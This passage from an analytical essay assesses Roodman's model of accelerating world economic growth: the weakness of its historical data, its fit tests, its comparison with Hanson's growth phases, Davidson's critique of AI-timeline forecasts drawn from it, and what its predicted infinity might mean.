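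Rounding adds a smaller error. McEvedy and Jones rounded figures above 100 million to the nearest 5 million. If they rounded their world totals this way, the recorded rise from 210 million people in 700 CE to 220 million in 800 could actually have been anywhere from 5 million to 15 million.

Other population estimates don't provide much of a check. Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman acknowledges that their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. Guinnane points out that Maddison took many early populations directly from McEvedy and Jones, changing only 23% of their country figures for the year 1000. HYDE, which supplies Roodman's weights, also draws on McEvedy and Jones. The weights reduce the influence of uncertain observations but can't correct an error shared by all the observations.

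Most of Guinnane's criticism concerns studies that compare countries, while Roodman needs only world totals. The broad finding that growth has accelerated would hold even if the ancient figures were very inaccurate. If output in 10,000 BCE was a tenth of Roodman's figure, average growth over the next ten thousand years would be 0.06% a year instead of 0.04%, still far below modern rates. If the ancient figures assume exponential growth, that would also tend to hide acceleration within that period rather than create it.

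The finer details are much less certain. Of the 35 scored observations, 21 date from 1500 or earlier, and they help determine both B and the size of the shocks. The fitted shocks are too small if McEvedy and Jones smoothed over real booms and collapses, and too large if their errors vary randomly from one date to the next.

The weak data also make it hard to tell gradual acceleration from a sudden break. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's forum post, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, provisionally accepted his point that the data aren't good enough to show whether growth was already speeding up much before the industrial revolution. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Separate histories of regions that had little contact before 1500 could provide independent tests, but Roodman found too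 little data for them. Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, and McEvedy and Jones give only seven figures for the Americas up to 1500.

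## How well does the model fit the takeoffs of history?

The preferred fit appears to match history well. Roodman ran 10,000 rollouts starting from GWP in 10,000 BCE, and actual GWP stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. He drew slightly different parameter values for each rollout, so their spread reflects uncertainty about the parameters as well as random shocks.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Roodman chose the parameters to make this one history probable, so it should run close to the middle of the rollouts. The rollouts also spread out enormously. With the parameters held at their published values, about 57% of rollouts have exploded by 2019, so any finite output in that year falls below about the 43rd percentile.

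A stricter test uses the model to predict each observation from the one before it. Given output in 1870, for example, the Feller formula gives a probability distribution for output in 1913, and the recorded figure falls at some percentile of that distribution. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 100, and a high one should not make the next more likely to be high.

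The preferred fit passes the test of even spread, with a p-value of 0.489. If the model were right, chance would produce a mismatch at least this large about half the time. But with only 35 points, the test is hard to fail. For the fit to fail, the share of percentiles below some level would have to be off by about 22 percentage points, for example 72% below the median instead of 50%. Roodman suspects that the fit passes only because the sample is small. The two fits that use annual data after 1950 fail this test.

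All four fits fail the test of independence. For the preferred fit the p-value is 0.007, so if the percentiles were independent, such a strong link between neighboring ones would arise less than once in a hundred times. The model assumes that only the current level of output affects what happens next, but in the historical record unusually good periods tend to follow one another, as do poor ones.

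### The industrial revolution and the slowdown after it

These tests are partly circular, because the parameters come from data that already include the industrial revolution. Roodman therefore also tested each date using only earlier data. For 1820, he fitted the model to figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. The actual GWP of $741 billion was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, although the fits for those dates already included some of the industrial takeoff. The last four figures, from 1990 to 2019, were all at low percentiles.

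If the percentiles for the 14 dates in this test were independent, there would be about a 1% chance of three in a row above the 90th. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

The drift formula, sY^B + δ, shows where the model fits poorly. The middle column below gives the growth rate that the formula implies at each period's starting output, calculated from the published parameters of the preferred fit. The last column comes from Roodman's GWP series.

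| Period | Growth from the formula, per year | Recorded growth, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Growth speeds up within each period, so the opening rate is slightly too low as a benchmark. Even allowing for that, the model predicts too little growth in the nineteenth century. Without shocks, the formula takes GWP from $1.1 trillion in 1870 to about $1.6 trillion in 1913, while the recorded figure is $2.8 trillion.

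Recorded growth jumped ahead of the formula's rate in the late nineteenth century and was still ahead in the 1970s. Recorded growth then levelled off while the formula's rate kept climbing. A smooth acceleration can't reproduce a jump followed by a plateau, so parameters that fit the whole record reasonably well on average give too little growth for 1870 and too much for today.

The shocks are a poor match too. At 2019 output, the formula gives growth of about 7% a year with typical yearly shocks of 10 percentage points. In Roodman's annual data for 1950 to 2019, the standard deviation of growth was only about 1.4 points. The fitted equation would have world output shrinking in about a quarter to slightly over a third of those years, but it shrank only in 2009. The preferred fit uses one observation per decade for this period, so it doesn't reflect how smooth growth was from year to year.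 The shocks also have to grow with output because B controls both growth and the shocks.

### A million years of bad odds

The model has a different problem when the record starts in 1 million BCE. When it is fitted to that record, with annual data after 1950, it gives a 98% chance that the world economy never takes off. Roodman's series puts GWP at about $50 million in 1 million BCE, which is below the fitted tipping point of $77 million. Early output in the model therefore tends to decline, and only a long run of good luck can reverse that. In Roodman's series, output had grown eightfold by 300,000 BCE.

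Roodman offers two explanations for these odds, luck and an incomplete model. Luck is more plausible than it sounds, because only lucky worlds have people who can look back on their history (the anthropic principle).

Roodman's model leaves out an important way that economies recover from disasters. In a Malthusian economy, a plague leaves more land for each survivor, so incomes rise and the population recovers. Roodman's single equation doesn't include this effect, so one bad shock makes the economy more vulnerable to the next.

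An incomplete model seems a much stronger explanation than luck, which could be used to defend almost any model that gives early humans terrible odds. The odds are also suspiciously sensitive to data on the postwar economy, which should have little bearing on the prospects of 125,000 early humans. Replacing the annual figures after 1950 with one per decade, which removes 62 observations, cuts the estimated chance of never taking off from 98% to 61%, with a standard error of 51 points.

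### The forecast so far

The years since 2019 provide a small test of the model because their data were not used in the fit. Roodman extended his series after 2010 with growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the same method can extend it to 2026. In the IMF's *3Q World Economic Outlook* (2026), the fund's chief economist put world growth at around 3.3% in recent years. In *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*, 耿 and 刘 (2026) report the fund's October figures of 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast 3.1% for 2026.

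If gross world product grew 3.3% a year from 2020 to 2024, it comes to about $92 trillion in 2026, in the 1990 dollars of Roodman's series. This estimate is probably a little high because it assumes steady growth through the pandemic recession. Starting from 2019, the preferred fit gives a median of about $124 trillion for 2026, which would have required growth of 7.5% a year, more than twice the actual rate.

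Even so, the shortfall is only mildly surprising under the model, since about one rollout in six is at $92 trillion or less in 2026. Starting the same equation from 2026, without refitting it, moves the median explosion date from 2047 to about 2050.

The model does a little less well over a longer period. Starting from output in 1990, the preferred fit gives a median of about $330 trillion for 2026, and about one rollout in eight ends up at $92 trillion or less. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, since Roodman fitted it to data that included most of those years.

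The model passes these checks largely because its shocks are so big. If yearly shocks at 2019 output were 1.4 points instead of 10, with the same drift, the shortfall since 2019 would be about eight standard deviations. The large shocks make the forecast hard to refute with a few years of data, which is a weakness. Steady growth of about 3% a year looks very unlike the typical rollout, even when total output stays within the forecast range.

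### Separate phases of growth

Several curves together might produce a jump and a plateau even if one smooth curve can't. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes world output over two million years as a series of phases, each with its own constant growth rate. In its simplest version, output is the sum of four exponential terms. A fast-growing term can start out too small to notice, then overtake the others and determine how fast the whole economy grows.

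Hanson preferred a version with three phases and an extra parameter for how gradual each transition is. In it, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Its average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

Hanson's model should fit better, since it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three. He also ran a fairer test, using only data up to 1900 to predict growth over the next century. The sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase in output, close to the 37-fold increase in his data. His preferred version did worse, predicting a 22-fold increase.

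The preferred version also fits the present poorly. It puts the midpoint of the transition to industry in 2020, when growth should have been about 5.5% a year and still rising toward 11%. Hanson's data are adjusted upward for better and more varied goods, but this adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year between 1800 and 2000. The four-term version, in which growth in the latest phase is about 4.6% a year, comes closer to the postwar plateau.

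Separate growth phases also suggest that growth could speed up sharply. Growth in each of Hanson's phases was roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as in the one before, if the growth of animal brains counts as the first. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every one to three weeks. He thought this could happen within a century, but the estimate is based on three past transitions, and the timing is especially uncertain. Two of the dates his method produced, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000, and others ranged from 2067 to 2120.

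Roodman points out that adding up exponentials implies that the growth behind the industrial revolution was already under way, invisibly, among our ape-like ancestors. Hanson suggests that a new phase may instead become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, but then growth depends on scale, as it does in Roodman's model. Roodman also notes that an endless series of ever-faster phases would still reach infinity in finite time. The two models therefore differ less in their long-run direction than in whether growth accelerates steadily or in jumps, and the three high percentiles in a row favor jumps.

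### Can the model say when advanced AI will arrive?

Some people have used Roodman's model to estimate when AI will transform the economy. The model gives an even chance that growth reaches 30% a year by 2043. They argue that advanced AI will probably arrive by then, because it looks like the only plausible cause of such growth. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy who studied the model closely, thinks this reasoning is unreliable.

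Davidson's main objection is that the feedback loop between population and ideas in Kremer's theory, which held for most of history, has broken. Since about 1880, people in richer countries have had fewer children even as their incomes rose. Davidson prefers models in which ideas get harder to find, so steady technological progress requires a steadily growing number of researchers. These models can explain both the acceleration before 1900 and the fairly constant growth since. Growth in these models gradually slows if world population levels off.

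In Davidson's preferred models, constant growth follows from a growing supply of researchers. This answers one of Roodman's best arguments, that economists get constant growth only by assuming it. Roodman points out that American population growth has fallen, but that doesn't disprove Davidson's explanation, because the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time as more people go into research.

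Davidson also objects to the model's starting point. Roodman's equation uses the economy's size but not its recent growth, so it gives a median growth rate of 7% for 2020, when the richest economies were growing at about 2%. In the model, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. Going from 2% to 7% takes about 1.8 doublings, and going from 7% to 24% takes another 1.8. The model therefore starts about halfway to explosive growth and skips the slowest doublings.

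When Davidson forced the model to start from 2% growth, the median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to about 2110 or later. Starting from 3.5%, roughly the recent world average, moved it to about 2075. He doesn't claim that these versions are better, since the recent past may have been unusually slow. But because starting from the observed growth rate can move the forecast by decades, the model is a poor guide to when growth will reach 30%.

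AI could also restore the broken loop. If AI systems can do research, more output can pay for more of them, and they can produce more ideas and more output. Davidson would then take Roodman's projections more seriously. But using the model to predict AI timelines is circular, because the model assumes the loop is already running and so can't predict when AI will restart it. An AI-driven loop might also run at a very different speed, since people can copy AI systems and may be able to make them smarter.

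### What the infinity might mean

Roodman interprets the infinity as the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette do. They argue that when a model reaches infinity, it is outside the conditions in which it works, and a factor it omits has become important. Roodman suggests three such factors.

The first is the time that inventions take to spread. The equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads instantly, which may be a fair approximation when the economy grows by 1% a year but not when it grows by 1% an hour. Delays prevent output from becoming infinite, though it could still become enormous.

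Roodman also notes that his models leave out choice. They hold investment rates fixed or let them follow a set formula, while real people would change what they consume and invest as the world changed. Lastly, the models leave out nature, although production needs energy and resources.

Roodman tested the effect of limited resources in the many-input version of the model. In this simulation, natural resources slowly renew themselves, but production uses them up. At first the renewal brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. As output surges, it depletes the resources faster than they recover, and the economy collapses almost to nothing. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people would react. The simulation shows that growth in a model can accelerate without ending in infinite output.

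Roodman therefore reads the infinity in the model as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could break sharply upward or downward. He thinks AI is the most plausible route to an upward break. Computers already carry out basic operations about a million times faster than brains, and researchers are getting better at making them work like brains. The downward routes he considers include resource depletion and a collapse caused by AI.

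Starting from 2019, the equation fitted to history gives a chance of only about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes, so it makes permanent collapse almost impossible. The possibility of collapse comes instead from the resource simulation, whose depletion and renewal rates Roodman chose for illustration rather than estimated from history.
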